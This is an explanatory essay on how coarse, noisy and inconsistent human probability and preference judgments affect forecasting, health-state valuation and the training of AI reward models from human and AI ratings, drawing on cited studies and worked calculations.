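Suppose forecasters estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. One forecaster sees the first toss and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The variation in these forecasts is information because it is correlated with the outcome. A second forecaster follows the same rule but mistakes an unrelated toss for the first, so the variation is noise. A third sees no tosses but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so always says 36%,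 which is bias. Their expected Brier scores are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.20 respectively, where lower is better, compared with 0.1875 for always saying 25%. The first two forecasters both say 50% half the time and 0% half the time, so you can't tell from their forecasts alone which of them is drawing real distinctions.

For real questions, the model assumes that all the evidence about an event adds up to a hidden quantity Z*, which is normally distributed with variance 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster forms an impression Z of this quantity, and

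- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information = Cov(Z, Z*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything relevant. The forecaster does not notice the bias or the noise and reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was resolved, then calculated how much each component contributed to the difference in Brier score between two groups. Because the components' effects interact, the researchers averaged each contribution over all six orders in which the components could change. The table gives the reductions as percentages of the first group's Brier score. The last column shows the share of the total reduction that came from lower noise.

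| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Trained ordinary teams and superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
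| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

Lower noise therefore accounts for most of the gain from training and about half the gain from teamwork and selection. This surprised the researchers, some of whom had designed the training to reduce bias and had described superforecasters as unusually good at spotting subtle clues. They suspect training led people to use numbers more consistently, for example by teaching them that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1.

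Superforecasters' forecasts were still noisy. With the fitted values, noise one standard deviation above average would move a superforecaster's forecast from 50% to 80%, and an untrained person's from 50% to 89%. If that is even roughly right, a single superforecaster's forecast of 62% is much less precise than one might infer from the results of rounding thousands of such forecasts.

But "noise" in this model includes overconfidence as well as random scatter between repeated judgments. Someone who always says 95% when the evidence supports 80% would count as noisy. The training warned people about overconfidence, so some of its effect may have been to make forecasts less extreme rather than steadier. Satopää and colleagues also changed forecasts of 0% and 100% to 0.01% and 99.99%, which are extreme values on the model's scale and could inflate the noise estimates.

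Part of the noise must be real variation between people, though. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the model to averaged forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging could not do that if everyone exaggerated in the same way. To find out whether training makes an individual's judgments steadier, researchers would have to ask trained and untrained people the same questions more than once, without their remembering their earlier answers.

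### Where knowledge and judging skill come apart

Knowing a subject helps people tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it doesn't guarantee that they choose the right numbers. The senior Canadian analysts discriminated better than the junior ones, but experience had no detectable effect on their underconfidence. The St. Louis forecasters were good at estimating one kind of probability and poor at estimating a closely related one. In Tetlock's study, as Mandel and Barnes describe it, experts did better than undergraduates, but additional experience made no difference.

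Training in probability helped forecasters make better use of what they knew about world politics, but didn't add to their knowledge. Among people working alone in the Good Judgment Project, the estimated information was 0.34 with or without training, while noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70 with training.

Feedback can teach this skill, although the kind of feedback matters. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on their calibration improved it. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) instead told people what inflation had turned out to be. This reduced both over-forecasting and overconfidence, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. But the feedback also made forecasts noisier,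 perhaps because people reacted too strongly to the latest result. In one experiment, this noise cancelled out the gain in accuracy from less over-forecasting.

### The search for superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed research to find, train or assemble "superjudges", who would do for AI supervision what superforecasters did for forecasting. They had AI debate in mind, but thought much of the work would apply to other ways of learning from human judgment. They wanted unusually good judges because their intuition was that good arguments would correct a judge's mistakes only above some threshold of ability, and that debaters would learn to exploit the mistakes of judges below it. They did not know which side of the threshold most people are on.

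The analogy with forecasting is encouraging. Superforecasters stayed accurate for years, so they were not selected just by luck. Their skill came partly from methods that other people can learn, and brief training still helped forecasters a year or two later.

Irving and Askell distinguished judging skill from subject knowledge, and hoped that the ability to evaluate arguments would carry over between subjects even where knowledge does not. The St. Louis results and one of Irving and Askell's own informal trials give reason to doubt this. In the trial, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the debater who was lying. Skill at weighing arguments may not help someone who knows too little about the subject to understand them.

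Finding superjudges would also take many questions with known answers. Suppose 1,000 equally good judges, each right 75% of the time, take a test of 50 questions. About 2% of them will get at least 44 right by luck alone and look like superjudges. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 375 questions per judge to have an even chance of showing that a judge who is right 80% of the time is better than one who is right 75% of the time.

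### Learning without outcomes

The main obstacle is that overseers often never learn whether they were right. Forecasters eventually see what happened, though *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't use outcomes to track their accuracy. An overseer who prefers one essay or research plan to another may have nothing to check the choice against. Irving and Askell note that if developers had a source of truth for such questions, they would train AI systems on it directly. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not, then moving to harder ones. They also asked whether agreement with other judges, or with people who had more time to think, could identify good judges without known answers. That might work if errors are random, but it would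 reward judges for sharing a mistake.

The problem also affects the use of confidence ratings. Besides weighting individual choices by confidence, UK AISI suggests testing whether to give less weight to poorly calibrated raters, in a setting where the AI system knows more about the task than the rater. Suppose two raters with independent errors disagree about which answer is better. The best rule weights each vote by the log-odds that the rater is right, so a rater who is right 90% of the time should count 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. But if the first rater claims 90% and is really right 70% of the time, the ratio should be 2.1, and taking the claim at face value would give that rater far too much influence.

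Developers can detect errors of this size fairly easily by mixing questions with known answers into a rater's work. If a rater is right on 80% of the answers they call 90% certain, checking about 25 such answers gives an even chance of detecting the overconfidence. But showing that a forecaster can tell 60% from 62% takes thousands of outcomes. Giving overseers feedback on their calibration is therefore much more practical than training them to make very fine distinctions, or even finding out whether they can.

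The corrections may not carry over to the questions that matter most. Questions with known answers are likely to be easier than those nobody can check, and calibration changes with difficulty. The Canadian analysts' median underconfidence was 4 percentage points on easier forecasts and 11 on harder ones. In most earlier studies, people instead became more overconfident as questions got harder. A correction learned from easy questions could therefore be too small for hard ones, or even push the answers in the wrong direction.

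## Measuring how strongly people prefer one outcome to another

Overseers' probability judgments can also affect what an AI system aims for. Suppose a system can either guess the answer to a question or admit that it doesn't know. A right answer is the best outcome and a confident wrong answer is the worst, so the overseer has to decide how sure the system should be before it guesses. If the overseer says 90%, admitting ignorance is as good as a 90% chance of a right answer and a 10% chance of a confident wrong one.

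Economists call this kind of question a standard gamble. They set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and that of the worst to 0. If a sure outcome is exactly as good as a chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, its utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

This assumes that people value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. The probability a person gives also measures how much they like the sure outcome, so any coarseness in the probability carries over to the utility.

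If someone gives p only to the nearest 0.05, utilities of 0.58 and 0.62 both become 0.60, and the answers no longer show which outcome they prefer. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference, since 0.62 and 0.63 become 0.60 and 0.65.

Rounding does more harm near certainty. An overseer who wants the system to guess only when it is 99% sure accepts one wrong answer in 100 guesses, while one who insists on 99.9% accepts one in 1,000. Both thresholds round to 100%, which would mean the system should never take a risk.

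### Valuing states of health

Health economists use the standard gamble to measure how bad it is to live with an illness. They ask people to choose between living with the illness and taking a treatment that either restores full health or causes death. Health services multiply the resulting utilities by years of life to compare the benefits of treatments.

Brazier and Dolan (2005), in *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*, describe two common ways of finding p. In the "ping-pong" version, an interviewer alternates between low and high chances of success (10%, 90%, 20%, 80% and so on) and records the midpoint of the interval in which the person switches. In the "titration" version, people go down a list of chances in steps of five percentage points and mark which they would accept. The ping-pong version is widely used. For example, *Modeling SF-6D Health Utilities*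 describes a British survey in which 836 people valued 249 health states this way.

In the ping-pong version, the highest chance of success below 100% is 95%. Anyone who refuses a treatment with that chance gets a utility of 0.975 for the condition, whether they would accept a 1% risk of death to cure it or only a 0.1% risk. The correct utilities would be 0.99 and 0.999, so the first cure is worth ten times as much as the second, but the recorded values are the same. The only other possible value above 0.9 is 0.925. Yet utilities above 0.9 are common, making up over 19% of 992 standard-gamble valuations in *Analysis of SF-6D Health State Utility Scores*.

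People might well use finer values here if they could. Shmueli's *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life* (2005) examined more than 4,500 ratings that Israelis gave their own health. Scores ending in zero became less common as ratings approached 100. Similarly, Giustinelli and colleagues found that many people give finer probabilities near the ends of the scale.

Researchers can also replace death with a less terrible outcome. Suppose a moderate condition has a utility of 0.98. In a gamble between full health and this condition, a utility of 0.99 corresponds to a 50% chance of full health and a utility of 0.999 to a 95% chance. Even a coarse scale can separate these. Someone still has to value the moderate condition against death, but an error there multiplies both losses by the same factor, so one remains ten times the other. Brazier and Dolan similarly valued most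 conditions against the worst one on their list and only the worst one against death. The interviewer in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* could offer patients a gamble between an excellent and a poor breast reconstruction.

### Inconsistent values

How researchers ask about a gamble can change the answer by more than rounding does. Brazier and Dolan compared two methods, titration and ping-pong, with 58 staff and students at a British medical school. For the four conditions that people valued first, average utilities were 0.04 to 0.14 higher with titration than with ping-pong, and three of the four differences were statistically reliable. People refused to take any risk in 25 of about 203 valuations with titration, compared with 6 with ping-pong. Titration may have anchored people near the top of the scale, because its list starts at 100%.

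Each person then used the other version for the remaining three conditions, and the differences nearly vanished, probably because the first method still influenced people's answers. With the ping-pong version, one condition averaged 0.875 and another averaged 0.883, although the second was identical except that it left people with less energy. (Different groups valued the two conditions.)

In *The influence of the ratio bias phenomenon*, Pinto-Prades, Martinez-Perez and Abellán-Perpiñán (2006) had 200 economics students value four health conditions and varied only how the risk of death was written. Half the students saw deaths out of 100, and the other half saw deaths out of 1,000. The average utility of one mild condition was 0.790 in the first group and 0.902 in the second, which means the average acceptable risk of death was 21% in the first and 9.8% in the second. People seem to react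 to the number of deaths and partly ignore the total. As a result, curing a severe condition looked 2.9 times as valuable as curing the mild one in the first group, and 5.3 times as valuable in the second.

A second experiment asked 360 members of the Spanish public to choose between two risky treatments for an injury. The average acceptable risk of the worse outcome was 37% when risks were stated out of 100 and 17.6% when they were stated out of 1,000.

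Even a person who understands the probabilities perfectly may not weigh them as the formula assumes. *QALYs without bias?* found that losses counted twice as much as gains for the median participant. Suppose someone treats the sure condition as their starting point, so that full health is a gain and death is a loss. If they are indifferent at p = 90%, the condition's utility u satisfies

0.9(1 − u) = 2 × 0.1u,

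so u is 0.82 instead of 0.90. The study also found that most people gave too much weight to small probabilities, which calls for a further correction.

Researchers can avoid probabilities by asking about time. In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a condition, and an answer of seven years gives a utility of 0.7. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, used this method with 996 people in England. The values clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, and most corresponded to round numbers of years. *One-to-one versus group setting for conducting computer-assisted TTO studies* reports pilot studies in which many people answered five years but very few answered 4.5 or 5.5. So people round their preferences even when they give them in years instead of probabilities.

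Devlin and colleagues excluded 23 people who gave all ten conditions the same value, and 61 who valued the worst possible condition at least as highly as the mildest one they saw. Time trade-offs and standard gambles also often give different values for the same condition, according to *Decision processes underlying health state valuation* (2023).

These discrepancies can affect which treatments people get. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's health service, now recommends a newer set of values from time trade-offs by 1,200 British adults. *EQ-5D population norms for England* reports that the worst condition has a value of −0.567 in the new set and −0.285 in the one by Devlin and colleagues. Negative values mean that a condition is considered worse than being dead. The two studies used different tasks, participants and statistical models, so the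 gap does not measure the effect of the task alone.

### Differences too small to notice

Rounding can hide a preference that someone has, but people may also fail to notice that one option is slightly better. Economists usually assume that this never happens, as Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, offered an alternative. In the simplest kind of semiorder, a person prefers x to y only if

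u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where u is utility and δ is the smallest difference the person notices. If the difference is no larger than δ in either direction, the person is indifferent. Luce also allowed δ to vary along the scale.

Suppose an overseer with δ = 0.05 compares three answers, A, B and C, with utilities of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68. The overseer is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers C to A, so indifference is not transitive.

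No scale can fit these choices if indifference means equal scores. A and B would need the same score, and so would B and C, which would make A and C equal too. A scale with a threshold fits, but it does not fix B's exact position. Even if we know δ and the utilities of A and C, B's utility could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.65.

Still, comparing two answers with a third can show which is better even when the overseer cannot tell the two apart. C is noticeably better than A but not noticeably better than B, so B must be better than A. C must also be better than B, because C is noticeably better than A and B is not.

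### Scoring and choosing

Researchers can ask people to rate each item or to choose the better of two. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed that ratings do not necessarily provide more information than choices if people make larger errors when they rate than when they choose. This holds even though two ratings show which item is higher, while a choice does not reveal the ratings.

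The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give every item a number or to pick the item with the higher number in each pair. They then converted the numbers into choices, counting each tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when choosing | Errors when rating | Median time when choosing | Median time when rating |
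|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

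Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the "errors" there are disagreements between workers. Choosing was faster than rating and had a lower error rate in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not choose by rating both items in their heads and comparing the ratings. Rounding may explain part of the gap in error rates, since a worker who gives two items the same round number creates a tie. None of the tasks asked how likely something was, so the results may not fully apply to probability judgments.

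But a choice between two items provides only one bit of information, so a lower error rate does not guarantee better estimates. To compare the methods, Shah and colleagues assumed that each item i has a true quality wᵢ. A rating is wᵢ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. In a choice between i and j, the person picks i if wᵢ − wⱼ plus noise with standard deviation σ_o is above zero.

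With n ratings spread evenly over d items, the expected squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. For n choices spread evenly over all pairs, the error of the best method in the worst case is at most

(5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n, where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the furthest that any item's quality can be from the average. There is also a lower bound of 0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n. Both methods' errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so collecting more judgments does not change which one is better. Choosing is better if its noise is low enough compared with the noise in ratings.

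The bounds are too loose to show how low σ_o must be for choosing to do better than rating. They guarantee that choosing does better only if σ_c is at least 33 times B, which would make the ratings almost useless. A rough calculation for a large set of items of similar quality suggests that, with equal numbers of judgments, choosing does better if σ_o is below about 1.13σ_c. If people chose by subtracting one private rating from another, σ_o would be 1.41σ_c and rating would do better. Choosing therefore has to be moderately easier than rating both items and subtracting.

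Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both methods on a few items with known answers. They also tested the estimates on three tasks, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group. Choosing gave about half the squared error of rating for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a smaller error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the error rates had been similar, rating was slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Before scoring, the researchers rescaled the estimates and the true values to the same range, which supplied information about the scale that choices alone could not provide.

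Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. If only one pair connects two large groups of items, any error in that comparison shifts all the estimates in one group relative to the other. The upper bound on the total squared error then grows as d³, compared with d² if each item is compared with a few others spread well across the set.

### Recovering strength of preference

A single choice shows which option someone prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it or whether either option is good. Devlin and colleagues also collected seven pairwise choices from each participant, but these gave only relative values, so the researchers needed the time trade-offs to locate full health and death on the scale.

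Repeated choices can recover relative strength if people are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option give the difference between the two scores. If the true share is p, the standard error of the estimated log-odds after n independent choices is about

1/√(np(1 − p)).

When 62% of people prefer A to B, 100 choices give a standard error of 0.21 in the log-odds of choosing A. When 99% prefer A, the same precision takes about 2,400 choices, because so few people choose B. Comparing both A and B with an option halfway between them would cut the total to about 1,140 choices, for much the same reason that a less extreme bad outcome helps in a standard gamble.

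But these frequencies measure the strength of a preference relative to the noise in people's choices. Nearly everyone would choose $101 over $100, although the extra dollar hardly matters to them. A standard gamble could show how weak this preference is. Many people would give up a sure $100 for a gamble that pays $101 or nothing only if the chance of winning was about 99% or higher. But this method again relies on people making fine probability judgments.

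Repeating the question also fails to reveal a small preference if people notice differences only above a strict threshold, as in a semiorder. Someone who has to choose between A and B without noticing a difference may pick each half the time, however often we ask. If the noise is gradual instead, the better option would win slightly more often, perhaps 52% of the time, but we would need about 1,700 choices for an even chance of distinguishing that from 50%. Comparing both options with a third may reveal the difference sooner.

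## Training reward models on coarse human ratings

Developers can infer from repeated choices how strongly people prefer one answer to another, or they can ask directly, for example on a scale from −3 ("B is much better") through 0 ("about the same") to +3 ("A is much better"). Much of this detail never reaches the reward model.

### Where the detail disappears

According to Kagrecha and colleagues, researchers in several published projects typically reduced each multi-point rating to "better" or "worse", sometimes with a third category for ties, before training their reward models. These projects include Meta's Llama models and the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues.

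Suppose several raters compare answers A and B. Pick a cutoff y, such as 0. Let n_A be the number of ratings above y, and n_B the number below −y. If s = n_A/(n_A + n_B) is the share of these ratings that favor A, the loss for the pair is

−s ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − s) ln σ(r_B − r_A).

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If no rating passes the cutoff in either direction, the pair adds nothing to the loss.

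Counting preferences discards their strength. With y = 0, ratings of +1 and +3 both add one to n_A. If two raters say +1 and a third says −3, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln 2, or 0.69, above B's. The same gap gives the lowest loss if two raters say +3 and the third says −1. But the average rating is −0.33 in the first case, which leans towards B, and +1.67 in the second, which leans towards A. Raising the cutoff to 1 removes the weak preferences.

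As a result, the reward model learns how widely people agree that one answer is better, not how much better they think it is. Suppose 95% of raters slightly prefer a neatly formatted answer to a messy one, while 70% strongly prefer an answer without a serious mistake because the other 30% miss the mistake. The score gap is 2.9 for formatting but only 0.85 for the mistake. If the two effects add up, a neat answer with the mistake will outscore a messy answer without it.

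### How many comparisons a small difference needs

Let p be the chance that a rater prefers the better answer. When the score gap g is small, the Bradley–Terry model gives p ≈ ½ + g/4. After n independent comparisons, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. If we don't know in advance which answer is better, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires the share to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The test has an even chance of detecting the difference when

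n = 0.96/(p − ½)² ≈ 15/g².

| Score gap | Share preferring the better answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,500 |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 250 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 64 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 18 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7 |

An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about twice as many comparisons. (Earlier calculations in these pages used one-sided tests, which need about 30% fewer.)

A reward model can combine evidence from different prompts if the same feature matters in all of them, so it does not need 1,500 labels for one pair of answers. Suppose citing a source raises an answer's score by 0.1, whatever the prompt. Then every pair in which only one answer cites a source is evidence about that 0.1. If the answers are otherwise about equally good, 1,500 such pairs with one label each are as informative as 1,500 labels on a single pair.

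The standard error of the estimated effect is about 2/√n, where n is the number of pairs that differ in the feature. If half of the 64,000 pairs in the summarization work differed in a feature, the standard error would be about 0.01, and an effect of 0.1 would be easy to detect. If only one pair in a thousand differed, the standard error would be 0.25, and the same effect would be too small to distinguish from noise. So "better or worse" labels can be enough to detect a small effect when the feature is common, but even a fairly large effect may be missed when the feature is rare.

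Real data are less convenient than this. If one answer is already a 90% favorite for other reasons, the pair provides only about a third as much information about the feature as an evenly matched pair would. The reward model also has to detect the same feature across different prompts. But variety among the pairs helps if raters only notice gaps above some threshold, because a small advantage will push some nearly noticeable gaps over it, much as adding noise before rounding lets averaging undo the rounding.

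### Putting strength of preference into the loss

Developers have tried several ways of using the strength that raters report. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three:

- **Margins.** The Llama 2 developers subtracted a number from the score gap before computing the loss: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A strong preference therefore needs a larger gap to reach the same loss.
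- **Scaling.** The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that strong preferences counted for more.
- **Soft labels.** Another group turned each level into a probability, such as 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%. The loss is then lowest at gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that someone has to choose these numbers by hand, and that none of the methods includes a model of how raters pick a level. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a rater perceives the score gap with some random noise and reports the level that the noisy impression falls into. If ζ_k is the upper boundary of level k, then

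P(rating is k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − (r_A − r_B)).

The probability of each level is the difference between two such values, and the loss is the negative log of the probability of the level the rater chose. Training adjusts the boundaries along with the reward model. A seven-level scale has six boundaries, which are set by only three free parameters if the scale is symmetric. With two levels and a boundary at zero, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

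For example, if the boundaries are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater has a 12% chance of saying that A is much better, 26% of saying better, 24% slightly better and 20% about the same. The rater has an 18% chance of preferring B.

The model also lets us calculate how much information a rating can add to a simple choice, measured as Fisher information. If one kind of judgment provides twice as much Fisher information about the gap as another, it needs half as many judgments to reach the same precision. The values below use the boundaries above.

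| True score gap | Information from a choice | Information from a seven-level rating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.28 | 6.2 |

If the model is roughly right, finer ratings therefore help most when one answer is clearly better, and add little when two answers are almost equally good. At a gap of 3, about 95% of raters choose the same answer, but their ratings still vary. At a gap of 0.1, even a scale with infinitely many levels would provide only 0.33 units of information per comparison, which would reduce the number of comparisons needed from 1,500 to about 1,150 at best.

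Afsharrad and colleagues also tested an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a penalty for each boundary between levels. Each penalty is large if the predicted gap is on the wrong side of that boundary, so the total loss grows as the prediction gets further from the rater's level. With either loss, if the reward model puts every training example in the right level, multiplying all scores and boundaries by a constant above 1 lowers the loss further. They therefore added a penalty for large boundaries to stop them from growing without limit.

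They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as reward models, using two datasets with seven-level ratings, and measured how often each reward model ranked the better answer higher on two benchmarks. The table shows each method's average over the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric boundaries | 71.1% |
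| Scaling | 69.4% |
| Margins | 69.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 68.0% |
| Ordinal regression, independent boundaries | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 66.8% |

The symmetric version came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but its lead was modest. The other two ordinal methods did worse than scaling and margins, so a proper statistical model does not guarantee a better reward model. The published tables give no margins of error for these scores.

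None of these 12 comparisons includes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores strength ratings. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric version with the ordinary loss on one language model, one dataset and one benchmark. The symmetric version made 282 errors and the ordinary loss made 433. This is the paper's most direct evidence that strength ratings help, but it comes from a single setup where the symmetric version did unusually well.

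They also report that when the reward models were wrong, the average gap in favor of the worse answer fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of this drop may only reflect a smaller scale, because the penalty on large boundaries tends to keep all scores small. An error of 0.5 is not mild if most correct gaps are also about 0.5. A better test would divide the gap by the typical spread of each reward model's scores.

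On 448 test examples, the symmetric version predicted the exact level 30% and came within one level 73% of the time. When the researchers fitted boundaries to finished reward models from the older methods, the best model came within one level 49% of the time. This suggests that the reward model learned something about strength from training with the levels.

The researchers also shifted labels by one level to imitate raters who use the scale differently. Even when they shifted every label, average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They conclude that the learned boundaries compensate for such errors. The result also suggests that reward models can rank answers well without very precise ratings.

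### Experiments with finer and coarser scales

Kagrecha and colleagues used fine ratings for a different purpose, to predict what a larger group thinks from a few people's answers. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives. People answered on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. The researchers used answers from up to 20 of them to predict how the other 19 people's answers were distributed.

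The study compared simple averaging with a small neural network. Averaging takes the distribution of the available answers and moves it towards the typical distribution over all questions. The network is trained to predict the distribution from the individual answers. It needed 54% fewer people than averaging to reach the same accuracy on the 11-point scale, and 44% fewer on a five-point scale. On a two-point scale, it needed about 17 people to match the accuracy of averaging with 18.

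Averaging does worse because it discards part of each answer. To estimate how many people would answer +2 or lower, it counts how many of the available answers are +2 or lower, so a −5 and a +1 count the same. But a +1 from a usually harsh person suggests that others will be more positive, and the network can learn to use this. When there are only two possible answers, averaging loses no such detail.

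These savings come from comparing two methods on the same scale. They are not evidence that an 11-point scale gives more accurate results than a two-point scale, because the methods had to predict a different distribution for each scale. The researchers also created the coarser ratings by converting the 11-point answers. For the two-point version, they assigned neutral answers to either side at random, which added noise that people choosing for themselves might not have.

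With loss functions closer to those used for reward models, the savings were 36% on the 11-point scale and 29% on the five-point scale. Training the network also takes ratings. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues, a project has 10,000 items with 20 ratings each, or 200,000 ratings in total. With the network, it would need 14 ratings per item, plus 20 more for each of 1,000 training items, or 160,000 in total, which is a saving of 20%. A project that buys only one label per comparison would find this hard to achieve, because it would have nothing to combine. The researchers assumed that equally good ratings would produce equally good reward models, and didn't train a reward model on the combined ratings.

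In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on finer and coarser ratings. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Each person used a five-point scale to say how much they agreed that an answer was toxic. The researchers then trained seven language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another AI model scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

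Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with two-point ratings. Ali and colleagues describe the five-point scale as 22% more effective than the two-point scale. But all the raters used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their answers to the coarser scales, dropping every neutral answer for the two-point version. The two-point models therefore had less training data, which could explain some or all of their disadvantage.

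The DPO loss in this experiment also depends only on which of two answers had the better rating, not on how much better it was. A finer scale can therefore help only by separating answers that would otherwise tie, for example when raters disagree that one answer is toxic and strongly disagree that the other is.

The same study provides better evidence for keeping detail when people disagree. Each answer had about three raters. Averaging their ratings and rounding to the nearest level reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for taking the most common rating. Both methods leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data is similar. When three people pick three different levels, no rating is most common and one has to be chosen at random, but an average still uses all three ratings. Keeping only the answers on which everyone agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039, probably in large part because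 it removed about 85% of the answers.

A fine scale is useful only if raters use the middle of it. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) planned to rate questions about scientific papers from 1 to 5 on the effort they required, the evidence behind them and their relevance to the paper. After a quarter of the work, more than 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, so the researchers switched to a scale of 0 or 1. They did the rating themselves, and their criteria were close to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a question refers to specific content in the paper. People comparing the overall quality of two essays might use the middle of the scale more.

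Sharma and colleagues could still give more than two possible scores after the switch. Adding up the three criteria gives each question a score from 0 to 3, and averaging over questions gives finer values. Questions by human reviewers averaged 1.57, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 model and 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several coarse judgments about different qualities can thus replace one fine judgment about overall quality, if the qualities are well chosen.

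### When AI systems give the ratings

AI graders now often decide whether an answer meets each criterion on a list, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

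*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that gave true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with graders that gave ratings from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two small language models on medical and scientific questions, using a weaker and a stronger grader. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings, and models trained with ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons.

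Ratings did better than verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, which would not be unusual if the two formats were equally good. Ratings did better in 7 of the 8 comparisons with the stronger grader, but in only 3 of the 8 with the weaker one. Many of the differences were small. On one medical benchmark, the smaller language model scored 0.164 with the stronger grader's ratings and 0.158 with its verdicts, while the standard deviation between runs was as large as 0.014.

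The stronger grader was less accurate in all four settings when it used ratings instead of verdicts, measured against the majority verdict of three more capable AI models. The models trained on its ratings still usually did better. One explanation is that training depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. A grader that is too harsh on every answer can still rank them correctly, and a rating can separate two answers that both fail a criterion. Ratings were also more repeatable than verdicts in seven of the eight settings.

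Fewer ties are useful only if the new differences are real. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, studied graders that change their verdicts when they judge the same answer again. Let q be the chance that a grader says a particular answer meets a criterion. The variation in single verdicts has two parts:

Var(verdict) = Var(q) + average of q(1 − q).

Var(q), the variance in the answers' chances of passing, comes from real differences in how the grader judges them, and the rest of the variance in verdicts is noise. We can't separate the two with only one verdict per answer. Suppose a grader passes every answer half the time at random. About eight of 16 answers will pass, and the criterion will seem to separate good answers from bad ones. If the grader judges each answer five times, most answers will pass two or three times, and the apparent difference will largely disappear.

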